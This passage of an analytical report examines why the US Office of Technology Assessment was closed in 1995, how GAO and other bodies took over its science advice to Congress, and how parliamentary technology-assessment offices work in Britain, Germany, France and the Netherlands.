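In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of lie detectors. According to The New Atlantis, OTA's findings were a significant reason Congress acted. Members may have had other reasons to protect employees, so nobody can say how they would have voted without OTA's study. But the Supreme Court later cited the study too, so it is unlikely that people valued it only because it suited one side in Congress.

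Sceptics could look up the research for themselves in this case, which gave OTA an advantage it lacked in other studies. Much of the argument about missile defence, for example, was about weapons that nobody had built.

OTA also saved Congress money. In 1994 it reviewed the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers over five years, and concluded that the upgrade was sound but that the agency had not thought enough about how it would use them. According to The New Atlantis, Congress used the options OTA set out to save several hundred million dollars, many times OTA's annual cost. The same article acknowledges that many other reports were forgettable and that nobody knows how many people in Congress read them.

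### Cutting Congress first

OTA was in difficulty before the Republicans won control of Congress. When Gibbons left in January 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser, Roger Herdman, a physician who had run OTA's health division, took his place. During the selection process, Board members warned Herdman that money would be tighter and reports would have to appear sooner. He reorganised the programmes and cut the number of managers. The same year, a handful of conservatives in Congress tried to end OTA's funding but made little progress.

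In November 1994, Republicans won the Senate and, for the first time in four decades, the House. Their programme, the Contract with America, promised to cut spending on Congress itself. They quickly reduced committee staff budgets, and Senate Republicans proposed abolishing OTA.

OTA accounted for about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. The federal budget was then $1.5 trillion, so closing OTA would not noticeably reduce the deficit. But the new majority intended to cut other people's programmes, and abolishing an agency that worked for Congress was a way to prove it was serious about spending cuts.

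Critics also attacked OTA's work. One Senate aide told the journal Science that its reports were "redundant and irrelevant to the decisions that members have to make". But Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, said Congress was cutting off "one of the most important arms of Congress".

Houghton and a few supporters from both parties, including members of OTA's Board, tried to save it. Their efforts, including a last-minute proposal to move it into another congressional support agency, failed, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Congress ended its funding but did not repeal the 1972 Act, so the agency still existed in law, but without staff or a Board.

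The majority got little praise for the saving. Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, found that the press tended to treat the closure either as short-sighted or as the end of another congressional perk, like free ice deliveries and subsidised haircuts.

### Could Congress get the same work elsewhere?

According to the Congressional Research Service, critics in 1995 argued mainly that OTA duplicated the work of others. They suggested that GAO, the National Academies, the universities or the Congressional Research Service itself could take over.

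This was an old complaint. In 1970 Lester Jayson, who headed what later became the Congressional Research Service, told the House subcommittee planning OTA that his own staff could do the work, and that one agency would need less support than two. But Kunkle recounts that he also warned that his staff had no experience defending controversial findings in public. That was a serious drawback, since a study of missile defence or explosives was bound to provoke opposition.

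The New Atlantis found that no other organisation, inside or outside Congress, matched the range of OTA's work, and that OTA overlapped little with the other agencies. But Congress may not have needed OTA, even if it was unique. If committees could easily find the same expertise elsewhere, they should have managed well enough after it closed in 1995.

Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House that January, thought they would. He has argued that members should talk to scientists directly and that OTA was an unnecessary middleman. If he was right, we might expect the committees that had relied most on OTA to have called more outside experts after it closed.

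Ban, Park and You (2022), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, found the opposite. They collected records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and sorted the witnesses by type of organisation. They also counted the reports each House committee requested from OTA between 1990 and 1995. The Small Business Committee requested one. The heaviest users were the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space and Technology committees, with 55.

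Their method, called difference-in-differences, compared the change in the two House committees that used OTA heavily with the change in the other House committees from 1987 to 2000. It also allowed for the subject of each hearing. Anything that affected all the committees equally should cancel out, leaving whatever was specific to the two that lost the most when OTA closed.

Before OTA closed, 7.3% of witnesses came from universities and think tanks, and the two groups of committees were following similar trends. Afterwards, that share fell by at least 24%, or nearly two witnesses in every hundred, in the two committees that had used OTA heavily, relative to the other committees. The total number of witnesses at their hearings also fell at first but soon recovered, while the fall in research witnesses continued.

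Committee staff choose and prepare witnesses, and Ban and colleagues suggest that the two committees could not make up for OTA's absence because Congress had cut their staff too. OTA's analysts may also have helped the committees find the right experts. Under either explanation, OTA seems to have brought outside scientists into Congress, although Gingrich's argument implied that it kept them out.

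The study's estimate rests on only two committees, so anything unusual about either could distort it. The staff cuts affected every committee, but they may have done more harm to those with the most technical work. Republicans also took over every House committee at the same time, and the new chairmen of these two may have preferred other kinds of witness. Finally, the data cover only public hearings, so they leave out what members learned in private, for example by telephoning a physicist, as Gingrich wanted them to do.

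Ban, Park and You (2024), in *Congressional Capacity and the Search for Specialized Information*, study the closure again with the same method and report a "stark decline", but this is not a check by independent researchers. Still, the critics offered no evidence as good as this for their claim that Congress could do without OTA.

### Was OTA too slow?

Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee after 1994, said OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". The complaint was fair, because OTA's own team had found the same problem in its best reports.

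Julie Gorte, a former OTA employee, told The New Atlantis that the agency dealt with termites in the basement, not the wolf at the door. A late report on a slow problem could still be useful to a later Congress. OTA's team found laws that drew on reports up to five years old. In November 2001, after the anthrax letters to senators and news organisations, lawmakers at a hearing cited OTA's 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction. But OTA needed new funding every year, and a report that became useful eight years later did little to win it support.

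Slowness can't have been the decisive reason OTA was closed. Herdman was already trying to speed up the work, and Congress could have ordered OTA to write shorter studies. The National Academies often took longer than OTA, yet Congress asked them for more studies after 1995. One difference was that executive agencies usually paid for the Academies' work, so it did not count as spending by Congress on itself.

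### Distrust, a low profile or too few users

Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis, thinks that many leading Republicans also wanted to close OTA because they considered it too liberal, though they rarely admitted this in public. Resentment over missile defence lingered, and a few remembered the dispute over Edward Kennedy's influence. They suspected OTA of using its reputation for neutrality to undermine conservative policies.

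A concealed motive is hard to prove, but other evidence makes this one plausible. The 1993 attempt to end OTA's funding also came from conservatives, and OTA's own team had noticed that its reports seldom offered an option for smaller government. But some of OTA's strongest defenders were Republicans who had served on its Board, and Congress had increased OTA's budget at the time of the missile defence dispute. Distrust probably made Republican leaders willing to lose OTA, but it does not explain why they waited until 1995 or why so few other members objected.

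Kunkle, writing shortly before the closure, blamed OTA's caution under Gibbons. Its low profile pleased the committees it worked for, but it also made OTA look like an information service, which Congress already had in the Congressional Research Service. Kunkle thought OTA's efforts to satisfy Congress had revived the argument that another agency could do OTA's job.

This explains why the charge of duplication was believable, though mostly wrong. But a higher profile might not have saved OTA. Russell Peterson's attempt to set his own agenda had put it at risk of abolition in the late 1970s, and the missile defence paper had raised its profile mainly among people who disliked it. The Congressional Research Service kept a lower profile than OTA and survived. Unlike OTA, it answered questions from individual members, so every office in Congress had a reason to want it.

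Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists attributes the closure to this lack of demand. She argues that both parties had come to trust OTA but too few members used it. Ordinary members could not request studies, and requests from committees were unevenly spread, as the figures for Small Business and Energy and Commerce show. The large group of new members who arrived in 1995 hardly knew OTA existed.

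OTA's polygraph study and its review of the Social Security computers were useful for decisions Congress had to make, so Goldman goes too far when she says that OTA never achieved salience. The problem was that OTA was relevant to a few dozen chairmen and their staff, while its survival depended on the votes of 535 members. Surveys of its users could not have revealed this, because they left out the people who had no use for it.

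Party control made that small group of users even less secure. Democrats held the House from OTA's founding until January 1995, so no House Republican had been able to request a study as a committee chairman. Republicans had a say in what OTA studied through their equal numbers on the Board and the practice of getting the senior minority member's consent, but they had less reason than Democrats to think of it as their own adviser. When the Democratic chairmen lost their positions, OTA lost its most important users in the House.

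The new Republican chairmen could then have asked for studies themselves. Walker had just taken over one of the two House committees that had used OTA most, but he seems to have thought it was too slow to be worth keeping. So a shortage of users can't be the whole explanation either. Republican leaders must also have preferred the savings to the advice, and their distrust of OTA made that choice easier.

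The closure also counts against Guston's theory of double accountability, since OTA had ties to both politicians and scientists. A defender could reply that the ties to politicians were always weaker than they looked, because they ran through a 12-member Board and a few committees.

The evidence best supports the view that OTA was closed when it was because Republicans had promised to cut Congress first, and that it was the easiest agency to give up because it had few users. Distrust probably mattered too, though it is harder to document. The complaint about slow reports was accurate, but Congress could have dealt with it without closing OTA. The critics relied most on the claim that others already did the same work, which has the least support.

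## Have the bodies that took over OTA's work done better?

None of Congress's other advisers has taken on all of OTA's work, though critics said in 1995 that they could. GAO has written technology assessments since 2002 and now produces many on AI. It has also fixed one of OTA's weaknesses by accepting requests directly from the minority party's committee leaders. But GAO is mainly an auditor, and its disputes with the White House over spending have put its science work at risk too. The Congressional Research Service answers questions much faster than OTA did, and the National Academies carry more authority among scientists, but neither offers the kind of study OTA specialised in.

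### An auditor takes up technology assessment

Congress gave GAO this role through spending bills and accompanying committee reports. In 2004 members of both chambers introduced bills to write it into law, and the Senate version would have added a five-member advisory panel and $2 million a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither bill got out of committee. For fiscal year 2008 Congress provided $2.5 million for the work, less than an eighth of what OTA received in its last full year. GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year.

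In its spending law for fiscal year 2019, Congress encouraged GAO to create a more prominent science office. GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019 with 49 staff. The team had grown to 116 by 2021, according to GAO (2022), and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025. The team seems to have fallen well short of that, since it now has a little over 100. It still has no statute of its own, whereas OTA still has one but has no funding.

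Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's Board, argued in 1995 that GAO was a poor substitute for OTA. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes his figures, which show that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at GAO. GAO's new team has narrowed that gap. In 2025, GAO counted 42 people with doctorates on the team, about a quarter of its projected staff.

GAO's team does not replace OTA on the same scale, because it is smaller than OTA was and many of its staff also work on audits. The team issued 23 audit reports in fiscal year 2024 and six technology assessments in calendar year 2024. OTA released around 50 reports a year at its height, according to AIP's *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*, although many of those were shorter papers.

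### Who asks, and who checks the answer

A GAO assessment has four phases: initiation, design agreement, message development and external review. For each study, GAO convenes a panel of 15 to 25 outside experts, usually with help from the National Academies. The panel advises on the scope and methods at the start and reviews the draft at the end, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), a review that Congress ordered. (The National Academy of Public Administration is separate from the science academies.)

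The panel gives GAO access to specialists it could never employ full-time. But its members review a study they helped to design, so they may overlook their own early mistakes. GAO has also arranged for National Academies staff to review some of its work, which should help.

GAO sets its agenda differently from OTA in two ways. It takes requests from both committee chairs and ranking members, the senior members of the minority party, whereas OTA's law made ranking members go through the chairman. GAO's team also often starts assessments itself, without permission from a board of politicians, a freedom Russell Peterson wanted at OTA but failed to keep. In 2023 it published one such assessment, on fusion energy, for four committees and eight other members who had expressed interest.

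GAO can start its own studies, but it gives priority to requests and legal mandates. These take up at least 95% of its resources, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026).

Ordinary members usually still can't commission an assessment, but they can ask for informal help. In 2024 the team held more than 90 consultations with over a dozen committees and more than 20 individual members or their staff. That is a wider group than OTA's few dozen chairmen, though still a small part of the 535-member Congress.

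### What GAO has told Congress about AI

Brown lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has published or begun since 2019, and eight of them have AI in the title. Those eight cover subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and the environmental effects of generative AI. Judging by their titles, only one, on AI for cybersecurity, comes close to the catastrophic risks defined in the draft Great American AI Act.

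One of the eight looked at forecasts of storms, floods and wildfires. GAO found that machine learning could make these forecasts faster and better, but that gaps in the data and a lack of trust were holding it back. The assessment offered five policy options, including filling data gaps that can make forecasts less accurate in rural areas. GAO's assessments did not include policy options before 2019, so the newer ones are closer to OTA's in this respect.

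GAO also writes two-page "Spotlights", which usually take three months. Its March 2024 Spotlight on deepfakes reported that detection tools had limited effectiveness in real-world conditions. It also warned that disinformation may keep spreading after someone identifies the video as fake. A member drafting a law to label deepfakes could learn from it that labels alone might not be enough.

Even short reports can become outdated quickly. A Spotlight on generative AI in health care, published in September 2024, reported that about 70 drugs developed with some help from AI were in clinical trials and that none had reached the market. Those figures were from December 2023, nine months before publication.

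It is hard to tell what Congress did with any one of these reports, but GAO has better evidence that Congress used its experts. In 2023 and 2024 they commented on 17 draft bills, many of them about AI, for eight committees and five individual members. In one case they advised a committee's staff for six months before the committee voted on several AI bills, sometimes answering within 24 hours. OTA's critics complained that it didn't understand Congress's timetable, and GAO has clearly done better in that respect. But informal comments on a draft bill don't go through an expert panel, so they rely on the judgement of whichever staff answer.

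The effects of the team's audits are easier to trace because the audits end in recommendations to named agencies. By early 2025, its science audits since 2019 had produced 210 recommendations. Agencies had agreed with 194 and carried out 94.

### A quick answer or an authoritative one

The Congressional Research Service answers questions from any member of Congress. The National Academy of Public Administration reports that the Service handled 62,769 confidential requests in fiscal year 2018 with about 600 staff. A member who wants to regulate a large technology company can ask how to do it, or ask about the good and bad effects of a particular plan. The Service checks technical claims against the scientific consensus and makes no value judgements. Checking against consensus is less helpful when scientists have not reached one.

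Confidentiality makes members more willing to ask questions, but it also prevents scientists from checking most of the answers. Members of opposing parties may receive memos framed around different questions, so the Service does not have to give both sides the same document. Its public reports avoid this problem, and it issued or updated about 3,000 of them in 2018. But it does no formal technology assessments, and in 1999 it broke up its science policy division and moved the staff to other units.

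At the other extreme, the National Academies mainly produce consensus studies, in which a panel of experts agrees on findings and recommendations. Scientists widely regard these studies as the gold standard. But a panel that has to agree is badly suited to comparing options when the choice depends on values, as Blair's example of the electricity industry showed.

Contracts still slow the Academies down. Federal agencies usually pay for the studies, so Congress may depend on an agency for the money to study that agency's own programme.

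### The 2019 review

Congress asked for the review because some members wanted OTA back and others thought GAO could do the job. It told the Congressional Research Service, one of the agencies under review, to hire the reviewers. A panel of five, supported by a study team that interviewed 127 people, compared what Congress needed with what it was getting.

The panel thought that GAO's technology assessments and the Research Service's quick answers generally met Congress's needs. It found modest gaps in access to outside experts, in personal advice and in reports that take less than a year. Nobody had clear responsibility for horizon scanning, which means looking for technologies that may matter to Congress in future. The panel then rated three ways to fill the gaps:

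| Option | Would it meet Congress's needs? | Is it easy to set up? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and the Research Service | Medium | High | High |
| Create a new agency | High | Medium | Low |
| Strengthen both and add a small advisory office | High | Medium | High |

It recommended the third option. The new office would do the horizon scanning and help committees to hire science advisers of their own.

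The panel gave three reasons for doubting that a new agency would last. Some of the opposition that had closed OTA might still exist. A third agency would overlap with the other two. And Congress would find its advice helpful but could pass laws without it.

The last reason is the strongest, since OTA had closed for lack of users. But the panel did not evaluate a restored OTA. Its second option gave a new agency the shorter studies, horizon scanning and networking, while GAO kept the full technology assessments. The panel's members later explained that they had not considered reviving OTA because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO instead. One of them, Michael McCord, told a House committee that reviving OTA would not be a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen not to do it for 25 years. That is a fair reason to doubt that a new OTA would survive, but it is not evidence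 of which arrangement would give better advice.

The panel had doubts about GAO too. Auditors look back and compare a programme with a standard, while an assessment has to look forward and weigh alternatives. Some interviewees thought GAO's assessments lacked the depth of OTA's, and some said it did not have a strong reputation among scientists. GAO's officials replied that it had changed before, having begun in 1921 by checking payment vouchers and taken up programme evaluation in the 1970s. The panel did not think auditing and assessment were incompatible, but it wanted GAO to create a core team that would do no audits.

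GAO wrote in March 2025 that it had substantially closed the gaps. It had started a series on emerging technologies, and the second paper, from April 2026, covers neural implants, general-purpose robots and ways to reduce space debris. But GAO was assessing its own work, and the panel had asked for an independent review after two years. There has been no survey of the science team's users as thorough as the one OTA's own staff carried out in 1993, so nobody can say with confidence whether Congress and scientists trust the team more than they trusted OTA.

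### Why Congress keeps its budget office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost, and the majority often dislikes its estimates. In March 2017 it estimated that a health bill from House Republicans would leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. House and Senate leaders appoint the CBO's director, who has little formal protection because either chamber can vote to remove them.

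CBO has survived because Congress needs its analysis. The National Academy of Public Administration points out that the House and Senate budget committees cannot complete the annual budget resolution without it. A majority that wanted to abolish CBO would first have to rewrite Congress's procedures.

No vote had to wait for an OTA report, so Congress lost only OTA's advice when it closed the office. But CBO's position would be hard to copy, because every spending bill needs a cost estimate and very few bills need a 200-page study of a technology. That position also leaves CBO little freedom to choose its subjects, so it would make a poor early-warning office.

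Each of the four bodies gives up something different:

| Body | Who sets the questions | Who chooses the head | Who pays | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's science team | Committee leaders of both parties, laws and GAO itself | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, through GAO's budget | Legislators have little power to remove GAO's head |
| Congressional Research Service | Any member or committee | The Librarian of Congress, a presidential appointee | Congress, through the Library's budget | Scientists cannot check confidential answers |
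| National Academies | Mostly federal agencies | Their own members | Mostly federal agencies | Legislators lose most of their control over agenda, head and money |
| CBO | Mostly the budget process | Leaders of the House and Senate | Congress | The office has little freedom to look ahead |

Of the bodies in the table, only OTA guaranteed both parties an equal say in choosing its director. The lack of such a guarantee has recently become a serious problem for GAO.

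### A fight over spending reaches the science team

GAO also helps to enforce a 1974 law that restricts the president's power to withhold money Congress has approved. GAO has found that the Trump administration's budget office broke this law 12 times, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (2026).

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted along party lines to cut GAO's funding by nearly 49%, to $415 million. Republicans said Congress should lead by example and spend less. Democrats pointed out that GAO had nearly 40 open investigations into withheld money, and that the bill would also stop it from suing agencies under the 1974 law. The same bill gave CBO more money, according to Today Headline's *House GOP advances bill 'gutting' government watchdog*. Saving money was therefore probably not the only motive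 for cutting GAO's funding.

Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general (the head of GAO), wrote to Congress that the cut would force him to shed 63% of his staff. In a list Duffany quotes, he said GAO would drop studies that committees had requested and move the staff working on them to work required by law. It would also stop all technical assistance and curtail its investment in science and technology. The science team had little to do with the dispute over withheld money, but it would have been among the first affected.

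The cut did not become law. Congress gave GAO $811.9 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as the year before. GAO has been shrinking anyway because prices and pay have risen. It has requested 5.9% more money for 2027, but even that would pay for 10.2% fewer staff than it had in late 2024. A 2027 spending bill would provide an increase nearly that large, as Heller (2026) reports in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*.

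GAO has also gone almost a year without a permanent head. Orice Williams Brown has been acting head since Dodaro left on 30 December 2025. By law, a ten-member commission from both parties and both chambers recommends at least three candidates to the president, but it never met this time, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the budget office that GAO had found to be breaking the law. Ueland's boss there, Russell Vought, has said GAO should not exist.

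Ueland told senators in November that he would not be anybody's "lackey" and that he supports GAO's existence. The Senate committee approved him on 1 December by eight votes to seven, with every Democrat against. Two Republican senators had doubts. John Curtis of Utah now supports Ueland after getting commitments about independence, but Thom Tillis of North Carolina is blocking a fast-track vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*. The full Senate has not yet voted, and Democrats take control of it in January.

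In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that the agency's staff could keep doing rigorous work and still lose the credibility that makes the work useful. The Bureau of the Budget had lost Congress's trust in much the same way. Jack Brooks had the same worry about the head of GAO when he redesigned OTA's board in 1972.

The rules meant to protect an independent GAO head from politicians could make the problem last, because they also protect a head whom half of Congress distrusts. A comptroller general serves for 15 years. In Marshall-Genzer's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026), former comptroller general David Walker explains that Congress can remove one only by impeachment or by a joint resolution, passed for specific reasons and signed by the president. Convicting an impeached official or overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds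 of the Senate, so the new majority would almost certainly need votes from the other party.

### Does a large host protect a small unit?

The 2019 panel expected GAO's reputation to protect its science work, and it partly has. The programme survived several years when Congress's spending reports did not mention it. OTA was easy to abolish because it had its own line in the budget, whereas a member who wants to close GAO's science team would have to single it out within a much larger agency. The team can also draw on GAO's lawyers, economists and contacts on almost every committee.

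But GAO is large and has more enemies than a small technical office would, and the team shares all of them. The team also has few defenders of its own, because members who value GAO usually value it for its audits. Daniel Schuman, who heads the American Governance Institute and has long campaigned for better technical advice to Congress, wants an independent assessment office with its own budget line, according to Duffany. That would make the work more visible, but also make the office as easy to cut as OTA was.

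Dodaro wrote in his letter that he planned to cut work that committees had only requested and keep work that laws required. This suggests that the team would be better protected if Congress required some technology assessments by law, as it already does with many of GAO's audits.

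## How do parliaments outside the United States handle the tension?

European parliaments began to set up technical advisers in the 1980s with OTA as the obvious model, but none of the four largest efforts copied it closely. In Britain, politicians advise on which subjects to cover and officials control the text. The German parliament hires a research institute, French members of parliament write the reports themselves, and the Dutch institute chooses its own subjects.

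| | Britain | Germany | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees it | MPs, peers and a few outside experts | One member from each parliamentary group | 18 deputies and 18 senators | The institute's own board |
| Who chooses topics | Staff, on the board's advice | The research committee, from proposals by parties and other committees | Parliament, which refers subjects to the office | The institute |
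| Who writes | Staff and visiting PhD students | A research institute | Members of parliament | The institute's researchers |
| Who checks the work | Colleagues, outside experts, government departments and the board | Outside experts, then the members who accept the report | The members, with help from a council of 24 experts | The institute's board |
| Who pays | Parliament, while research bodies fund the students | Parliament, under a contract | Parliament | The education ministry |

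### Short briefings for Westminster

A group of British parliamentarians created the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989. Learned societies and scientific foundations funded it as a charity for its first three years, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of such offices. Both houses of Parliament took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000.

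The scientists also sit on the same board as the politicians, whereas OTA's scientists had a separate council that OTA's Board could ignore. EPTA lists the board's members as ten MPs, four peers and four outside scientists and engineers. Silverman, whom the Royal Society nominated, is one of the outside members. The politicians reflect the balance of parties in Parliament, so the governing party usually has more seats than any other.

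That would matter more if the board controlled POST's work. The older EPTA guide says the board determines everything POST does, but POST's *What we do* describes the board's role as only advisory.

*The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026) describes how POST chooses subjects for its briefings. Bennett runs POST, so he knows the procedure well but is not a neutral judge of the results. Members, their staff and committee teams can suggest subjects. POST's staff check that nobody else in Parliament is doing the same work, then rank the suggestions by use to members, timing, the value POST would add, and overlap with the parliamentary libraries. They take a shortlist to the board, which meets about four times a year.

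A PhD student, supervised by a member of staff, usually does much of the research and drafting during a 13-week placement. The student reads the main literature and interviews up to 15 people from universities, companies, campaign groups and government. The main text can't exceed 3,600 words, and it contains no conclusions or recommendations from POST.

Two parliamentary colleagues read the draft first, mainly to check that it is impartial and clear. It then goes to outside reviewers, who include academics, people with a stake in the subject, the government department concerned and POST's board. These reviewers have ten working days and may comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus. The head of POST makes the final check.

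Politicians and civil servants therefore see a draft before the public does and can press for changes. But they are only some of the reviewers, and a parliamentary official makes the final decision. By contrast, OTA's Board had to approve the release of a full report.

A POST briefing takes three to six months, while a full OTA report typically took more than two years. The briefings are also much shallower. A student with 13 weeks can summarise what experts know and where they disagree, but could not have organised OTA's tests of explosives. POST produces about 30 major briefings a year with 13 permanent staff, partly because outside research bodies pay for the students.

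In January 2024 POST published a briefing on AI in teaching and assessment. Three MPs cited POST's research in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. Bennett counts 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited POST between January and July 2025, including a House of Lords committee report on AI companies. POST's work was probably used more often than that, because members don't always name their sources and private meetings leave no record.

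A citation is weak evidence of trust, however. Bennett describes a 2023 review of research on legislatures, by Ouimet and colleagues, which found that members use evidence to make decisions, to understand a subject, and to serve political ends, all of which produce citations. The review also found that legislators use evidence more when they know and trust the provider, which is a good argument for an office inside Parliament.

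POST also brings in eight academics, who each spend three days a week in Parliament while keeping their university jobs. One of them covers AI. They can help a committee question a minister about AI, but they don't test models. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the executive, does that.

### A German institute on a five-year contract

In 1973 the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, proposed an office to assess technology for the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the German parliament. The parties argued about it for 16 years. TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* describes the three plans that they were considering by 1989:

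- The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, by then in government, wanted a committee to commission studies from an outside institution.
- The Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit of about 15 people inside the Bundestag.
- The Greens wanted a foundation that members and outside experts would run together.

Germany's governing parties used their majority to adopt their own plan for the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German initials), which opened in 1990. The Social Democrats joined the motion that made it permanent in 1993.

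A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the office from the start. The parliament's handbook, Bundestag (2025), gives three reasons for keeping the office outside the parliamentary administration: closer links with existing experts, more administrative flexibility and less risk of party-political influence. The staff work for a scientific institution with a reputation to protect, which should make them less willing to change a finding to please a member.

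The contract gives the Bundestag a sanction that Congress never had. If members lose confidence in the institute, they can replace it when the current contract ends in August 2028, without abolishing the office. But the Karlsruhe institute has won every competition since 1990, sometimes with partners, so it is hard to know whether the sanction has much effect. Members may be satisfied, or there may be few serious rivals.

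Members of the Bundestag have more say over what TAB studies than British politicians have over what POST studies. In spring 2026 the parliamentary groups and committees put forward about 50 proposals. TAB announced in July that the research committee had approved three full projects and nine short studies, including one on AI agents.

A few members, called rapporteurs, prepare these decisions. Each parliamentary group has one rapporteur, whatever its size, and the rapporteurs decide by consensus. According to TAB (2026), they need consensus at every stage, from choosing subjects to accepting finished reports.

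This protects small parties better than OTA's rules did, because even the smallest opposition group can propose a subject and withhold consent from subjects others propose.

The same rule could give the institute a reason to soften a conclusion that one party would refuse to accept. Such pressure is most likely to arise in the rapporteurs' discussions, where outsiders would find it hard to detect. Bimber's theory gives no reason to expect frankness, since it predicts only neutrality.

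TAB's reports reach members outside the research committee. According to the Bundestag handbook, committees took the lead on TAB reports 90 times between 1991 and March 2022. In 51 of those cases, the lead committee covered a subject other than research, such as agriculture, health or the economy. OTA's requests were more concentrated. But a committee can put a report on its agenda without reading it closely, and TAB admits that its download figures have a similar limit.

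### Three years for a short study of deepfakes

The German office's study of deepfakes, realistic but false recordings or images made with AI, shows how this system can fail on timing. The Bundestag's digital affairs committee suggested the subject, and work began in 2022. The office planned a short study, a format it describes as a way to give members prompt analysis of current questions.

The Bundestag's *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026) reports that two law professors delivered an opinion on the legal position in June 2023, but that staff changes delayed the project and the office did not use the opinion until 2024. Parts of it were out of date by then, so the office hired another lawyer to comment on the draft at the end of 2024 and updated the text in August 2025.

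An early election added to the delay, because the office cannot deliver its reports until politicians accept them. The rapporteurs resumed their monthly meetings only in September 2025, when several finished reports were waiting for them. The committee heard the deepfakes findings in December, and the Bundestag printed the study on 30 January 2026.

The study itself was useful. It found that German law had no explicit rules on deepfakes and that existing law left gaps, particularly for sexualised deepfakes of adults. Victims also reported that the authorities were often reluctant to prosecute. Technical defences had a problem too, since people who make deepfakes can use detection software to improve their fakes. The study set out options for changing the law, developing better tools and teaching people to be more sceptical.

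All five rapporteurs and the committee's chairman signed the foreword, so both the governing parties and the opposition endorsed the study as a sound basis for debate. Few reports on AI in Washington could get such broad political endorsement.

But the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, had already proposed a new criminal offence. Its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum strafrechtlichen Schutz von Persönlichkeitsrechten vor Deepfakes* (2025), was before the Bundestag in August 2025, five months before members had the printed study.

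Two public scandals followed in early 2026, one of them about the chatbot Grok, and the justice ministry published a draft law on digital violence. Härtlein (2026), the lawyer who had commented on the office's draft, describes the draft law as a response to those scandals. Members could use the study to judge the draft law, but nothing suggests the study caused the ministry to act.

The Karlsruhe institute had already worked on deepfakes for the European Parliament, where a panel of members oversees technology assessment and outside institutes carry out the studies. idw, a German science news service, reported that a Karlsruhe researcher contributed to an international study of deepfakes for the panel, which was published in 2021. Three years later the EU's AI law required developers to make deepfakes recognisable, but the panel can't take credit for the idea because the European Commission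 had proposed such a duty a few months before the study appeared. Using outside institutes lets the panel draw on researchers from several countries, and a multinational parliament may find their work easier to accept than one country's.

### French members who write the reports

The French parliament created its office, OPECST, by a unanimous vote in 1983. According to Delvenne's *Analyse socio-institutionnelle de l'OPECST*, parliament wanted to be able to judge the government's science and technology decisions independently. Members of Congress had wanted the same from OTA, but the French gave the job to politicians.

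OPECST has 18 deputies and 18 senators. Parliamentary groups hold seats in proportion to their size (OPECST, *Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*, 2019). The presidency alternates between the two houses every three years, and the first vice-president must come from the other house.

The office studies only questions that parliament refers to it, according to Birraux (2002) in *L'office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*. Referrals can come from a committee or from the governing bureau of either house, including at the request of a group's leader, 60 deputies or 40 senators. The opposition can therefore ask for a study without a committee chairman's help.

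OPECST then appoints some of its own members as rapporteurs. With help from parliamentary staff, they question the experts, write the report and sign it, whereas the German members with the same title supervise other people's work.

In November 2024 OPECST published *ChatGPT, et après ?*, a report on generative AI by a conservative senator, a Socialist senator and a deputy from the far-right National Rally. The three rapporteurs made 18 recommendations, several aimed at the international AI summit that Paris hosted the following February. OTA's analysts had avoided making recommendations partly because they were unelected, but the French rapporteurs were elected politicians.

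The arrangement solves much of the accountability problem, since the people who use the advice also produce it. A rapporteur who has spent months questioning engineers can explain the findings to colleagues in committee and propose amendments based on them.

Credibility is harder, because readers know that the authors have party loyalties and want to be re-elected. Crawford and Sobel's model suggests that readers will discount such a report, especially where they cannot check it. Having rapporteurs from rival parties reduces this problem, because a claim that the Socialist and the National Rally deputy both accept is unlikely to be propaganda for either party. But both deputies may make the same mistake about the science.

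The main safeguard against that is a scientific council of 24 experts. Rapporteurs often consult its members, according to OPECST (2023). But the politicians choose the experts and the president of OPECST decides when the full council meets, so the council has no more independent power than OTA's Advisory Council had. The Assemblée nationale calls OPECST an intermediary between politics and science, but the politicians write its reports.

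The office has nevertheless lasted more than 40 years, twice as long as OTA, and has built up its own expertise and a group of members used to working with scientists. If close involvement turns politicians into supporters, as it seems to have done with Stevens and Hatch at OTA, the French system produces more supporters than any other.

### A Dutch institute with its own agenda

The Rathenau Instituut in The Hague studies how science and technology affect society and organises public debates on the subject. When Dialogic's *Evaluation Rathenau Institute* (2018) described an expert committee's review of its work, the institute had about 50 employees, several times as many as POST.

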